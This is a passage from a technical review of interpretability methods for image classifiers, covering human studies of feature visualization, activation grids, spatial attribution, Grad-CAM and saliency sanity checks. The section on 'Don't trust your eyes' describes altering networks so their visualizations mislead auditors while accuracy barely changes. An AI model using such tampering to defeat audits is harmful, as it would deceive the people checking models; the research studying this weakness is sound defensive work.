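A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance, and a click on the peak scores 1. If the average value m is 0.7 and the clicked pixel has a value of 0.85, the score is 0.75. The adjustment is meant to make features that cover a small spot comparable with features that cover half the picture. The table gives the median scores multiplied by 100, how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were, and how confident people felt in their descriptions.

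| Network | Learned from | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

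All four foundation models were harder to interpret than ViT-B, a network of the same size trained on labelled images. This held when the researchers scored the same clicks against a different kind of heatmap, although ViT-S then fell below CLIP and DINOv3. People were most confident about DINOv2, even though they located its features least accurately and agreed on them least, so judging an interface by how clear it feels can mislead.

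The best predictor of a network's scores was how concentrated its features were. Networks whose features were active in small, compact regions had higher click scores (a rank correlation of 0.91) and better-fitting descriptions. DINOv3, whose training encourages such local features, did much better than DINOv2. Colin and colleagues also concluded that interpretability is unrelated to a network's capability, but the evidence for this is weaker. The correlation between click scores and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, which, with only six networks, is compatible with either no relation or a fairly strong trade-off.

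This is the most recent of the human studies, but it provides little evidence about feature visualization by itself because participants saw a synthesized picture, nine photographs and their heatmaps together. It still suggests that designers can't assume newer networks are easier to interpret.

### Networks whose pictures mislead

A picture of a neuron might be accurate but teach people little, or it might lead them to believe something false. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examine the second possibility in *Don't trust your eyes*. They call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on the images that matter.

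They deliberately altered networks to show that this is possible. The images that optimization produces on its way from noise to a finished picture look nothing like photographs, and they usually cause much larger activations. A network can therefore contain extra parts that barely affect how it processes photographs but determine the picture that optimization produces. In one altered GoogLeNet, the picture for each class was that of some other class. In another case, the pictures showed the Mona Lisa. Replacing all the class pictures lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, the researchers gave all 512 channels of one layer nearly identical pictures without changing the accuracy. Training a network against adversarial examples did not protect it from such alterations.

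Nobody had tampered with the GoogLeNet that Olah and colleagues studied, so these demonstrations aren't direct evidence against their pictures. They matter for audits because some researchers have proposed using feature visualization to check models before release, and a company with something to hide could alter its model to mislead the auditor. An auditor who knew about a particular alteration could probably detect it, but the company could then look for another. Geirhos and colleagues expected a contest like the one between adversarial attacks and defences, but said they did not know whether such deception would become realistic.

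Switching to photographs would not remove the risk. Geirhos and colleagues note that Nanfack and colleagues altered a network so that different photographs activated a unit most strongly, while the unit's feature visualization stayed the same. Bareeva and colleagues changed feature visualizations by training the network further, without adding special parts to it.

A test on the unaltered GoogLeNet is more relevant to ordinary networks. If the picture for "tabby cat" explains how the network recognizes tabby cats, it should activate similar units to a photograph of a tabby cat in the layers leading to that label. Geirhos and colleagues chose ten classes at random, made ten pictures of each, and ran them through the network. At every layer, they measured the correlation between the activations for these pictures and those for photographs of the same class. They scaled the results so that 1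 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a photograph of a cat was about as similar to the picture of a cat as to a photograph of a pizza. Hamblin and colleagues had seen signs of the same pattern when they compared class pictures for 50 classes.

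A reviewer suggested that any unusual image might fail this check, so Geirhos and colleagues tried photographs of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In all but the last few layers, two such photographs of the same kind of thing were still much more alike inside the network than a feature visualization and a photograph of its class. Unfamiliarity alone therefore does not explain the result.

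Their conclusion that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images is too broad for what they measured. They tested only pictures of whole classes, made from the logits, because researchers don't know for certain what units elsewhere in the network are supposed to detect. The semantic dictionary uses pictures of channels in the middle of the network, which are often much clearer, and nobody tested those. The defence of feature visualization also predicts part of the result. Photographs of the same class share backgrounds and lighting as well as the object, and a picture that isolates the cause should lack the shared backgrounds and lighting. But it should still contain the parts of the object, and by the middle layers the network has detectors for such parts. A similarity near zero in those layers is hard to explain if the picture contains the same evidence that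 the network finds in photographs.

Passing the check would not prove much either, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a unit responds to grass, and the network's training photographs always showed cows on grass. If the unit's visualization were a realistic cow in a meadow, the network would process it much like a photograph, but the viewer would still mistake the unit for a cow detector. Natural photographs pass the check automatically, and they have the same problem of correlated content. The researchers recommend using feature visualizations to explore rather than confirm, and always together with other evidence, such as photographs from the dataset.

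### What the strongest image can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better version of the method could remove these doubts, and proved that in one sense it could not. Their proof relies on the fact that a feature visualization shows where a function is largest, but the function can have almost any values elsewhere.

Let f(x) be the activation of a unit for an image x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the optimization works perfectly and gives the user the image x_max with the highest activation, the image x_min with the lowest, and their activations, f_max and f_min. The user must then predict f(x) for a new image. A user who ignores the pictures and always guesses the midpoint, (f_max + f_min) / 2, is never wrong by more than (f_max − f_min) / 2.

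The theorem states that for any rule that turns pictures into predictions, and any unit f, there is another unit f′ with the same pictures for which the rule is wrong on some image by at least half the range. No way of interpreting the pictures can therefore guarantee a smaller error.

Two functions can share the same maximizing and minimizing images, x_max and x_min, and still differ on the images between them. Suppose that on the straight line from x_min to x_max, with midpoint c, f₁ stays at f_min until c and then climbs to f_max, while f₂ climbs from f_min to f_max by c and then stays there. Both functions have the same lowest and highest values, attained at x_min and x_max, so the same two pictures describe them equally well. At c, however, f₁ equals f_min and f₂ equals f_max. The user has to make the same prediction for both, so it will be wrong for at least one of them by at least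 half the range. Knowing that f is a unit in a neural network doesn't help, because both functions consist of straight pieces, and a large enough network can compute any such function exactly.

The same pair of functions shows that the pictures also can't guarantee an answer to an easier question, whether a new image activates the unit closer to its maximum or its minimum. This remains true even if the user knows that the network came from training, or that the function only ever increases. If the user knows a low enough limit on how quickly the activation can change between similar images, they can at least tell which extreme is closer. The researchers proved a full guarantee only for functions that are constant, or that are straight lines in a single input. The straight-line case doesn't cover GoogLeNet, whose input has about 150,000 numbers.

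The theorem doesn't contradict the experiments, in which people used feature visualizations to pick the stronger photograph well above half the time. It concerns the worst case, establishing that a misleading unit with the same pictures exists but not how often training produces one. The experiments suggest that people's guesses about GoogLeNet's channels are right more often than not, at least at the extremes. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, and add that a user has no known way to tell in advance which units are misleading. The theorem also applies to any small set of strongly activating photographs, so it can't explain why photographs worked better than synthesized pictures.

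If the difficulty lies in how freely a unit can behave away from its maximum, simpler units should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet channels, using the human scores from the 2023 study. They started the optimization from photographs and measured the angle between successive steps. Channels whose first few steps ran straighter tended to have higher scores, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between angle and score. A second measure, of how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, showed no relation to the scores (0.02). They called the evidence preliminary and suggested testing the idea further by training networks to have more linear units.

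## The activation grid, which gives each image position its own picture

The activation grid covers the whole photograph at once, with one picture at each position, synthesized to match all the activations there combined. For mixed4d, this means 196 pictures. A semantic dictionary instead shows one position at a time, as a short list of channels. It can use the same 528 channel pictures for every photograph, but a grid needs new pictures for each one.

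### One picture for a whole activation vector

Olah and colleagues released the code in a notebook called *Activation Grids*. The program runs the photograph through GoogLeNet and keeps the activation vector v at every position of the chosen layer. For each vector, it starts from noise and optimizes a small image x, 48 pixels wide in the notebook's example, to increase the dot product

h(x) · v = Σ h[z] · v[z]

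where h(x) is the layer's response to the new image and the sum runs over all the channels. After 1,024 steps, the program trims two pixels from each edge and tiles the pictures into a grid.

This is the same objective used to visualize any direction, and here the direction comes from the photograph, so no one has to decide which combinations of neurons are worth visualizing. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* defends visualizing combinations by comparing neurons to letters. The 26 letters can spell every English word, but a person learns more about English from the words.

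Pictures of combinations could also help with polysemantic neurons. When a car activates channels whose individual pictures show dogs, a semantic dictionary would show several dogs. The picture in a grid cell has to excite the whole combination of channels, including any that respond to cars but not to dogs, so a car should fit the combination better than a dog.

The dot product doesn't guarantee this, because an image can score well by exciting a few channels very strongly. Suppose a layer has only two channels and the photograph's vector is v = (4, 3). The table compares three possible responses using three objectives. The first is the dot product with v, the second multiplies the dot product by the cosine of the angle between the response and v, and the third is the squared distance between them, which an optimizer would minimize.

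| Response to the new image | Dot product | Dot product × cosine | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 40 | 32 | 45 |
| (6, 4.5) | 37.5 | 37.5 | 6.25 |
| (4, 3) | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The plain dot product favours the first response, which ignores the second channel completely. Multiplying by the cosine favours the second, which has the right proportions but is stronger than the original. Carter, Olah and their co-authors adopted a version of this objective for the activation atlases, which apply the same technique to averages of vectors from many photographs:

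(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ · ‖v‖)ⁿ

With n = 0, this objective is the plain dot product, and a larger n puts more emphasis on the angle. The paper describes the optimized result as an "idealized image" of what would produce the vector. This is loose, because only the distance objective rewards an image for producing the vector itself.

Unlike the dictionary's four pictures, the grid uses every channel, but strong channels have a disproportionate influence. In the earlier invented example, a hundred channels at 50 had a higher total activation than four at 500. But if the new image reproduced the vector exactly, the four strong channels would contribute 1,000,000 to the dot product and the other hundred only 250,000, because the objective multiplies each activation by itself.

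The arbitrary scale of a channel therefore causes more trouble here than in the dictionary. Making a channel's activations ten times as large multiplies its term by 100. This may partly explain why whitening, which rescales the activations and removes correlations between channels, sometimes improved the atlas pictures. Those who used whitening said they didn't yet fully understand why it helped.

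### From edges to object parts

According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, the grids for early layers show edges, and those for later layers show more complex shapes and parts of objects. Comparing them lets a viewer follow one photograph through the network. The later grids contain more that a person could name, but they locate it less precisely because the number of cells falls from 784 (28 × 28) in mixed3a to 196 (14 × 14) in mixed4d and 49 (7 × 7) in mixed5b.

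A grid of equal squares doesn't show how strongly the network responded at each position. The objective discards this information too, because doubling v doubles the score of every possible image and leaves the best image the same. So a faint response to a blurred background could produce as vivid a picture as a strong response to the puppy's face.

Olah and colleagues corrected for this by making the area of each cell proportional to the magnitude of its activation vector. A cell whose vector is four times as large as another's is therefore twice as wide. The viewer can then give less weight to the small pictures. Like the dictionary, though, the grid doesn't show whether a position affected the label.

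Each cell also blends whatever the network detected at that position. A dictionary would list an ear, a snout and fur separately, with a bar for each, while the grid may merge them into one picture. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that concepts remain entangled in any display organized by position. The grid is better for an overview, while the dictionary is better for finding out which detectors were active at a particular position.

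### Why neighbouring pictures look alike

The notebook contains two versions of the program. The first, labelled "very naive", optimizes every picture independently. In higher layers, quite different images can match the same vector, so neighbouring cells may show different ones. The notebook's example is a set of dog snouts, some facing left and others right, described as visually distracting. This version also runs all the pictures through the network together, so it can run out of memory on early layers, which have more positions.

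The second version fixes both problems. To save memory, it draws a random batch of 64 pictures at each step. To make the pictures more consistent, it builds each one partly from images that all the cells share:

pictureᵢ = 0.7 · uᵢ + 0.5 · Σⱼ gᵢⱼ · sⱼ

Here uᵢ is an image used only for cell i, and s₁ to s₆ are the six shared images. The optimization adjusts all these images, then converts each sum into valid colours. The weights gᵢⱼ come from non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which finds six patterns of channels in the photograph's activations and gives each cell a weight for each pattern. The program scales the weights so that the largest weight for each pattern is 1.

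Two cells on the puppy's face may both have weights close to 1 for the first pattern and close to 0 for the others. Half of s₁ then goes into both pictures, and any change to s₁ changes both in the same way. If the snout in s₁ faces left, the snouts in both pictures will tend to face left.

The pictures are somewhat alike even before the optimization begins. If the starting noise is equally strong in every image, the correlation between these two is 0.5² / (0.7² + 0.5²), or about 0.34. In the first version it would be about 0. Random batching also gives the shared images more updates. Over 1,024 steps, the program draws a given cell about 330 times on average, whereas every cell in a batch updates each shared image it has a weight for.

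So some of the likeness between neighbouring cells comes from the rendering. It still reflects the activations, because they determine the weights, and cells share an image only to the extent that they share a pattern of channels. But a viewer who sees a row of snouts all facing left could wrongly conclude that GoogLeNet had represented the direction at each position. The boundary between the puppy and the kitten may also look sharper than the activations justify if the cells on either side draw on different shared images.

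A comment in the notebook's code addresses this concern. Each picture keeps a full set of its own parameters and could still become any image, so sharing only makes it easier to find solutions in which similar things look the same. The comment is right about which pictures are possible, because for any target image, some choice of uᵢ cancels the shared part and produces the target. Sharing also leaves the objective unchanged, whereas a penalty for differences between neighbours would have to be traded off against the dot product.

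But many images score about equally well on the objective, which is why the simple version produced inconsistent snouts. The parameterization influences which of these images the optimization reaches, so the comment doesn't show that the vectors account for the likeness a viewer sees. Rendering the same grid several times without sharing would help separate the effect of the activations from that of the parameterization. If the snouts still faced left every time, their direction would probably come from the activations.

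### Comparison with feature inversion

Feature inversion is an older way to turn activations back into an image. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, started from noise and looked for an image whose activations matched those of a photograph. In simplified form, they minimized

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ · R(x)

where Φ₀ is the photograph's activations for an entire layer, Φ(x) is the layer's response to the new image, and R penalizes extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

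The squared distance between a response h and a target v expands to ‖h‖² − 2h · v + ‖v‖², which shows how the two methods are related. Inversion also rewards a large dot product, but it penalizes a response that grows too strong. The grid's objective has no such penalty and therefore exaggerates. (The atlas article calls its own pictures "feature inversion" as well, although they use a version of the dot product.)

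An inversion of mixed4d would have to match all 196 activation vectors with one image. Neighbouring neurons respond to overlapping parts of that image, so the parts have to fit together, and a snout can be consistent from one position to the next without shared parameters. The activation grid makes a separate picture for each vector, and nothing in its objective requires adjacent pictures to be consistent.

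Mahendran and Vedaldi tested inversion on AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. The reconstructions' activations rarely differed from the originals' by more than 20% of the average distance between two photographs' activations. Reconstructions from all the convolutional layers looked like the photograph, though they were fuzzier in higher layers. Reconstructions from the layers after these, which combine information from the whole image, were jumbles of parts similar to those in the photograph, sometimes with several copies of the same object.

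Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to reconstruct images and recovered their colours and rough contours even from the first network's final output, the predicted class probabilities.

These results suggest that inverting mixed4d would produce a blurred image of the puppy and kitten. That image would show that the layer retains their shapes and positions, but not which patterns its channels respond to most strongly. An activation grid shows those patterns in exaggerated form, but it is a poor guide to how much other detail the layer retains. Neither method shows which of this information affects the label.

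Running inversion several times from different noise can show which image differences have little effect on a layer's activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, did this for a photograph of a spoonbill, a wading bird. Reconstructions from one late convolutional layer of a deeper network, VGG-VD, placed the bird's legs differently. All of them matched the layer's activations closely, so those differences in pose had little effect on the activations. The inconsistent snouts in the simple grid may reveal the same kind of ambiguity. The improved version is easier to look at because it hides this ambiguity. Showing several renderings of a selected cell would make it visible again.

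The same paper also describes caricaturization, a method more similar to the grid. It maximizes the dot product with the activations of a whole layer, but starts from the photograph instead of noise. Applied to a photograph of a red fox, the method exaggerated the fox's head when it used one late convolutional layer of the VGG-M network. When it used the layers above, it added more fox heads in the background, where the photograph had none. A grid cell could likewise show a convincing object where the evidence for it is weak, which is another reason to scale the cells by magnitude.

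Inversion avoids this exaggeration, but a close match in activations doesn't guarantee a meaningful picture. When Mahendran and Vedaldi greatly reduced the penalty R, the reconstructions still matched the activations very accurately but barely resembled natural images. The penalty partly determines how the readable reconstructions look, as the constraints on optimization do for a grid.

### The lack of tests with viewers

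No published experiment seems to have tested activation grids with human viewers, and people's scores with pictures of single channels may not apply to them. A cell's picture could be easier to interpret because the other channels narrow down what an ambiguous one is responding to, or harder because it mixes several things. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) examines a related assumption, that people understand a unit more easily if it responds to one visual pattern instead of several. If that is right, the mixture in a whole activation vector should make the grid harder to understand.

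In a study of inversion, Mahendran and Vedaldi showed 13 people pairs of images reconstructed from AlexNet with no penalty R, a weak one or a strong one, and asked which image's content was easier to understand. People preferred at least a weak penalty at every layer tested, and a strong one for very deep layers. But the study measured only which image seemed clearer, and didn't ask people to make any claims about the network that could be checked.

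The paper also checked its reconstructions automatically, by running them through AlexNet. When a reconstruction was made with a suitable penalty, AlexNet gave it the same label as the original photograph more than 80% of the time in most cases. The 2018 article reports no comparable check for its grids. A simple check would be to run each cell's picture back through GoogLeNet and measure the angle between the network's response and the original vector.

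Researchers could test the grid by showing people one cell's picture and two patches from different photographs, and asking which patch the picture came from. Both patches should strongly activate the layer, and some pairs should differ only in a detail such as the direction of a snout. Repeating the test with grids from both versions of the notebook would show whether the shared images help people choose correctly or only make them more confident.

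## Spatial attribution, from image positions to classes

An activation grid shows what GoogLeNet detected at each position of a photograph, but it doesn't show whether those detections affected the label. Spatial attribution estimates how much each position in a hidden layer (any layer between the input image and the logits) raised or lowered the logit of a class. In the photograph of the puppy and the kitten, positions on the puppy's head should raise the logit for "Labrador retriever", and positions on the kitten's face the logit for "tiger cat".

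### Activation times gradient

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses one formula in all its interfaces. The attribution of a neuron to class c is

A_c[x, y, z] = a[x, y, z] · ∂L_c / ∂a[x, y, z]

Here a is the neuron's activation and L_c is the logit for class c. The second factor, the gradient, is the rate at which the logit rises as the activation rises. A neuron gets a large attribution only if it is active and the logit is sensitive to it. Adding up the neurons at one position gives the attribution of that position:

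A_c[x, y] = Σ_z a[x, y, z] · ∂L_c / ∂a[x, y, z]

This example uses one position on the puppy and one on the kitten, in a layer with only three channels. All the numbers are invented.

| | Floppy ear | Striped fur | Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy: activation | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Puppy: gradient for "Labrador retriever" | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Puppy: gradient for "tiger cat" | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Kitten: activation | 1 | 6 | 4 |
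| Kitten: gradient for "Labrador retriever" | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Kitten: gradient for "tiger cat" | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The puppy's attribution to "Labrador retriever" is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × (−0.2) + 4 × 0.1 = 3.4, and its attribution to "tiger cat" is −0.6. The kitten's attributions are −1.2 and 3.2. The eye channel adds 0.4 to both classes at both positions, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so it is often more useful to subtract one class's attribution from the other's. "Labrador retriever" minus "tiger cat" is 4.0 for the puppy and −4.4 for the kitten.

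Rescaling a channel multiplies its activation by some factor and divides its gradient by the same factor, so their product stays the same. The attribution formula is therefore unaffected by a channel's arbitrary scale, unlike the semantic dictionary and the activation grid.

A gradient describes the effect of a small change, but multiplying it by the whole activation treats that rate as constant down to zero. Suppose the Labrador logit rises with the ear channel's activation until the activation reaches 3, then levels off. At an activation of 5, the gradient is 0 and so is the attribution, even though switching the channel off would lower the logit.

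A more direct method is to set one position's activation vector to zero, run the rest of the network again and see how far the logit falls. For mixed4d this takes 196 runs, whereas one backward pass gives the gradients at every position for one class. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, describes an early version in which Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and found that the label "Pomeranian" depended very strongly on the dog's face. Bau notes that this is slow and that the choice of covering is arbitrary. Setting activations to zero is also a choice, but a less arbitrary one, because zero means that a detector did not respond.

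### From one heatmap to a thousand classes

Olah and colleagues criticized ordinary saliency maps for two reasons. The first was that pixels are probably the wrong unit of attribution. A brown pixel on the puppy's ear means almost nothing without the pixels around it, and its value changes with the photograph's brightness or contrast. It is more useful to ask whether the floppy ear detected there mattered than whether that pixel did.

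"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" also criticizes saliency maps for showing only one class at a time and not letting the user examine a point more closely. A map for "Labrador retriever" might highlight a puppy's head, but it wouldn't show whether the same evidence supported "golden retriever" equally well.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" computes attributions from hidden layers to all 1,000 classes. For the layer mixed4d, this gives a table with a row for each of the 196 positions and a column for each class. Dimensionality reduction then shortens each row to a few numbers, keeping as much of the variation as possible, and these numbers set the position's colour. Positions that support similar classes get similar colours, so in the image of a puppy and a kitten, the two animals should appear as differently coloured regions.

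The display lays these colours over an activation grid whose cells are scaled by magnitude. Each cell then shows what the network detected, how strongly it responded and roughly which classes the response supported. When the user hovers over a cell, a legend lists the classes to which that position contributed most. Olah and colleagues say the colours provide "information scent", meaning cues that suggest where to look more closely. The term comes from research on how people search for information.

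A colour on a screen has only three numbers, so the compression loses a lot of detail. ImageNet has more than a hundred classes for breeds of dog, and two positions that favour different breeds may look almost the same. The legend restores some of this detail, but it lists the classes a position supports, so a user could easily miss evidence against a class, such as the kitten's −1.2 for "Labrador retriever".

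The user can also trace attributions from one hidden layer to another. Moving the cursor over a position shows saliency maps on the other layers, masking the parts that matter less to that position. For example, a user could point to the puppy's ear in mixed4d and see which positions in mixed3a contributed to the response there. This helps with a problem in the semantic dictionary, where the highlighted square may not contain everything that activated a neuron.

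The formula for this is the same as before, but it needs a single number to replace the logit. One natural choice is the dot product v · h_q, where h_q is the activation vector at the later position q and v is the fixed value that this vector takes for the photograph. The attribution from an earlier position p is then

A[p → q] = Σ_z a_p[z] · ∂(v · h_q) / ∂a_p[z]

Olah and colleagues thought attribution was well founded between adjacent layers, because the mapping between them is essentially linear. They were less sure about layers further apart, where an attribution can depend on the path taken between two states of the network. In their experience, attributions from high-level features to the output were much more consistent than attributions from the input.

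### Class Activation Mapping and Grad-CAM

Two older methods also attribute a class to positions in a hidden layer. Class Activation Mapping (CAM) works on networks that average each channel over all positions before a final linear layer. GoogLeNet does this after mixed5b, which has 7 × 7 = 49 positions, so its logit for class c is

L_c = b_c + Σ_z w[c, z] · (1/49) · Σ_{x,y} a[x, y, z]

CAM scores each position by Σ_z w[c, z] · a[x, y, z]. In this layer, the gradient of the logit with respect to any activation of channel z is w[c, z] / 49, so the formula from the 2018 article gives the CAM score divided by 49. Removing a position would lower the logit by its full attribution, so the approximation is exact here.

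This exactness holds only for the last layer before the average. Grad-CAM extends the idea to earlier layers and to other types of network. As Bau explains, it averages each channel's gradient over all positions and uses the average as that channel's weight:

α_z = average over x, y of ∂L_c / ∂a[x, y, z], and Grad-CAM[x, y] = Σ_z α_z · a[x, y, z]

In mixed5b the gradient is the same everywhere, so averaging it changes nothing, but in mixed4d the two formulas give different results. In the invented example, the average gradients for "Labrador retriever" are 0.4, −0.25 and 0.1, so Grad-CAM gives the puppy 2.4 instead of 3.4 and the kitten −0.7 instead of −1.2. Many versions of Grad-CAM then set negative values to zero.

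In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) show how this averaging can misplace credit. They made collages of four photographs in which two opposite corners showed the same class, then rewired the classifier so that each photograph had its own output, which the others could not affect. Grad-CAM still highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, although only one could have affected the score. The 2018 formula, activation times gradient, gave no credit to the disconnected photographs because their gradients were exactly zero. This is an advantage, but it follows from the mathematics, and the test doesn't show whether the formula distributes credit correctly within a photograph.

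Another difference, according to Olah and colleagues, is that CAM methods project the scores onto the photograph as a heatmap, so the user never sees what the hidden layer detected at the highlighted position.

### Two corrections for max pooling

The maps in the article use a modified version of GoogLeNet's gradients. Olah and colleagues found that max pooling made the exact gradients noisy and gave them checkerboard patterns, so they changed how the backward pass treats max pooling. They mention this change in a footnote, but it affects what the maps mean.

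Between mixed4e and mixed5a, a max-pooling layer reduces the grid from 14 × 14 to 7 × 7 by taking the largest value in each 3 × 3 window and moving the window two positions at a time. In the backward pass, the position with the largest value receives the window's entire gradient. If the two largest values in a window are 5.0 and 4.9, a tiny change to the photograph could switch the entire gradient from one position to the other. The windows also overlap, so positions along each axis alternate between belonging to one window and two. This favours some positions in a regular pattern regardless of the photograph.

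The first correction shares the gradient among a window's inputs in proportion to their activations. Suppose a window contains activations of 6, 3 and 1, with zeros elsewhere, and the logit rises by 1 for each unit the window outputs. The table compares the credit each activation receives with the drop in output from removing that activation alone.

| Activation | Credit with the exact gradient | Credit with the shared gradient | Drop if removed alone |
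|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 3.6 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The shared gradient estimates the effect of removing the largest activation more accurately than the exact gradient, which doesn't account for the 3 that would replace it. But the shared gradient also gives credit to the two smaller activations, which made no difference to the output. The shared credits add up to 4.6, which is what a pooling layer would output if it took a weighted average. GoogLeNet's pooling layer outputs the maximum, 6, and training adjusted the later layers to work with maximums.

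A question on the PyTorch forum, *How can I more efficiently reduce noise in the gradient*, includes a version of this correction for people who want attributions for particular positions. It replaces the maximum with the average of x² divided by the average of |x| plus a small constant, which prevents division by zero. In the example, this also gives about 4.6. According to a comment in the code, the gradient is allocated in proportion to activation, which would give 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. But the code differentiates the whole expression, which gives about 0.74, 0.14 and −0.26, so the smallest activation counts against the class. Two maps described as using a "smoothed" pooling gradient can therefore give the same position contributions of opposite sign.

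The second correction cancels the checkerboard patterns. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) describe the article's method as Gaussian blurring, which mixes each value with those around it. They studied the same kind of noise in networks that shrink their layers with strided convolutions, filters that move two positions at a time. In one example, a 2-by-2 filter has weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. Each input is multiplied by only one weight, so three quarters of the inputs have a gradient of 1 and the rest −1. This pattern looks like noise, but it accurately describes what the filter does.

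Herdt and colleagues tried to remove the pattern by averaging four copies of the gradient, each shifted by at most one position in each direction. In the example, every input then gets 0.5. This changes only the backward pass, so the network's predictions stay the same. To find out what kind of network would have such gradients, they also made the equivalent change to the forward pass and measured the modified network's accuracy on ImageNet. In a third method, they replaced each strided convolution except the network's first with a smoother substitute trained to imitate it.

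| Network | Original accuracy | Forward pass averaged | Trained substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 73.29% | 53.25% | 73.12% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 73.00% | 76.05% |
| ResNet-50 trained against adversarial examples | 57.89% | 56.10% | 57.86% |

For ResNet-34, the network whose gradients would naturally be smooth classifies images much worse, so a map with corrected gradients combines the activations of one network with the gradients of a rather different one. For ResNet-50, the difference is small enough that the correction might do little harm. The trained substitutes come close to the original networks, but a map made with them still describes the substitutes rather than the originals.

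Herdt and colleagues also tested the maps by altering the photographs. The deletion test removes the pixels that the map ranks highest and measures how quickly the class score falls. The insertion test starts from a blurred photograph and restores those pixels first. With DeepLift, an attribution method that compares activations with a baseline, averaging only in the backward pass improved the insertion score by 0.84% but made the deletion score 16.2% worse. Both figures are means over hidden layers. The deletion score may have worsened because strided convolutions actually make some pixels count more than others, and smoothing hides this.

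GoogLeNet does most of its shrinking with max pooling, so none of these percentages apply to it directly. The equivalent test would replace the maximum with the weighted average in GoogLeNet and measure the network's accuracy. No published study seems to have done this for the article's corrections. Until one does, the article's spatial maps are best regarded as smoothed estimates, in which fine differences between neighbouring positions may be unreliable.

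### Reliability tests on input pixels

When the 2018 article appeared, researchers already had reasons to doubt saliency maps. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant to every input and adjusted the network so that the shift did not change its output. Many attribution methods still gave different explanations. Kindermans et al. argued that a reliable method should satisfy "input invariance", meaning that its explanation should change only when the prediction's sensitivity to the input does.

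Activation times gradient fails this requirement when applied to pixels. For example, a network with one input, L = 2x + 1, has an output of 7 at x = 3, and the attribution is 2 × 3 = 6. If we add 10 to all inputs and change the offset to compensate, the network becomes L = 2x − 19. The same image now has x = 13 and the same output of 7, but its attribution is 26. The attribution therefore depends on the zero point for pixel values, which is a convention of image processing.

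This objection applies less to hidden layers. In GoogLeNet, max(0, …) sets each channel's zero point, and zero means that the detector did not respond. Someone could still reasonably choose a different baseline, such as a channel's average activation, and get a different map.

A second kind of test checks whether a map depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, working down from the top layer or changing one layer at a time. If the map barely changes, it can't be much use for finding faults in the trained network. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, and compared the maps using rank correlation and two measures of visual similarity, as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) explains.

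Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were among the popular methods that failed. Guided backpropagation passes only positive gradients back through the network and produces crisp outlines of objects. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies those outlines by a Grad-CAM map. Both could produce convincing pictures that depended little on the learned weights. Grad-CAM by itself did better, because its maps degraded as soon as the top layers were random. Bau points out that Grad-CAM maps are very blurry, and suspects that the fine detail in pixel maps conveys too much confidence.

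The results don't show whether the article's maps are reliable. Randomizing the layers above mixed4d would change the gradients but not the activations in mixed4d. Positions with strong activations would still tend to have large attributions, though with unpredictable signs, so the maps from before and after randomization might look fairly similar if the signs were ignored. A useful test would have to compare the signed attributions.

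*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the randomization test depends on the task. Each image in its experiments contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label. For example, one network learned to name a shape and another to name a digit in the same images. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that mattered and gave clearly different maps for a random network, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method. In a photograph with a single central object, the maps of trained and random networks may look alike just because both follow the object's edges. The image of the puppy and kitten is a better test because the correct maps for the two classes differ.

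Researchers still use the randomization test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a vision transformer designed to give a score for each patch of an image, and found that the maps changed greatly when the weights were random. This shows that the maps depend on the learned weights, but they could still give credit to the wrong positions.

### Tests that reach hidden layers

The comparison by Rao and colleagues is more relevant to the 2018 displays because it applied each method at the input, in a middle layer and in the last layer with positions. They used two networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, and again made collages of four photographs, but this time each photograph was of a different class and they did not rewire the network. The network had classified each photograph with at least 99% confidence when shown it alone. They measured the share of a class's positive attribution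 that fell on the photograph of that class. A map that spread attribution evenly would score 25%.

At the input, positive attributions from activation times gradient were almost as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it. The method was still poor in the middle layer, but in the last layer it did very well and was comparable to Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage in other studies may therefore come from applying it to the last layer, where much less of the network is left to explain.

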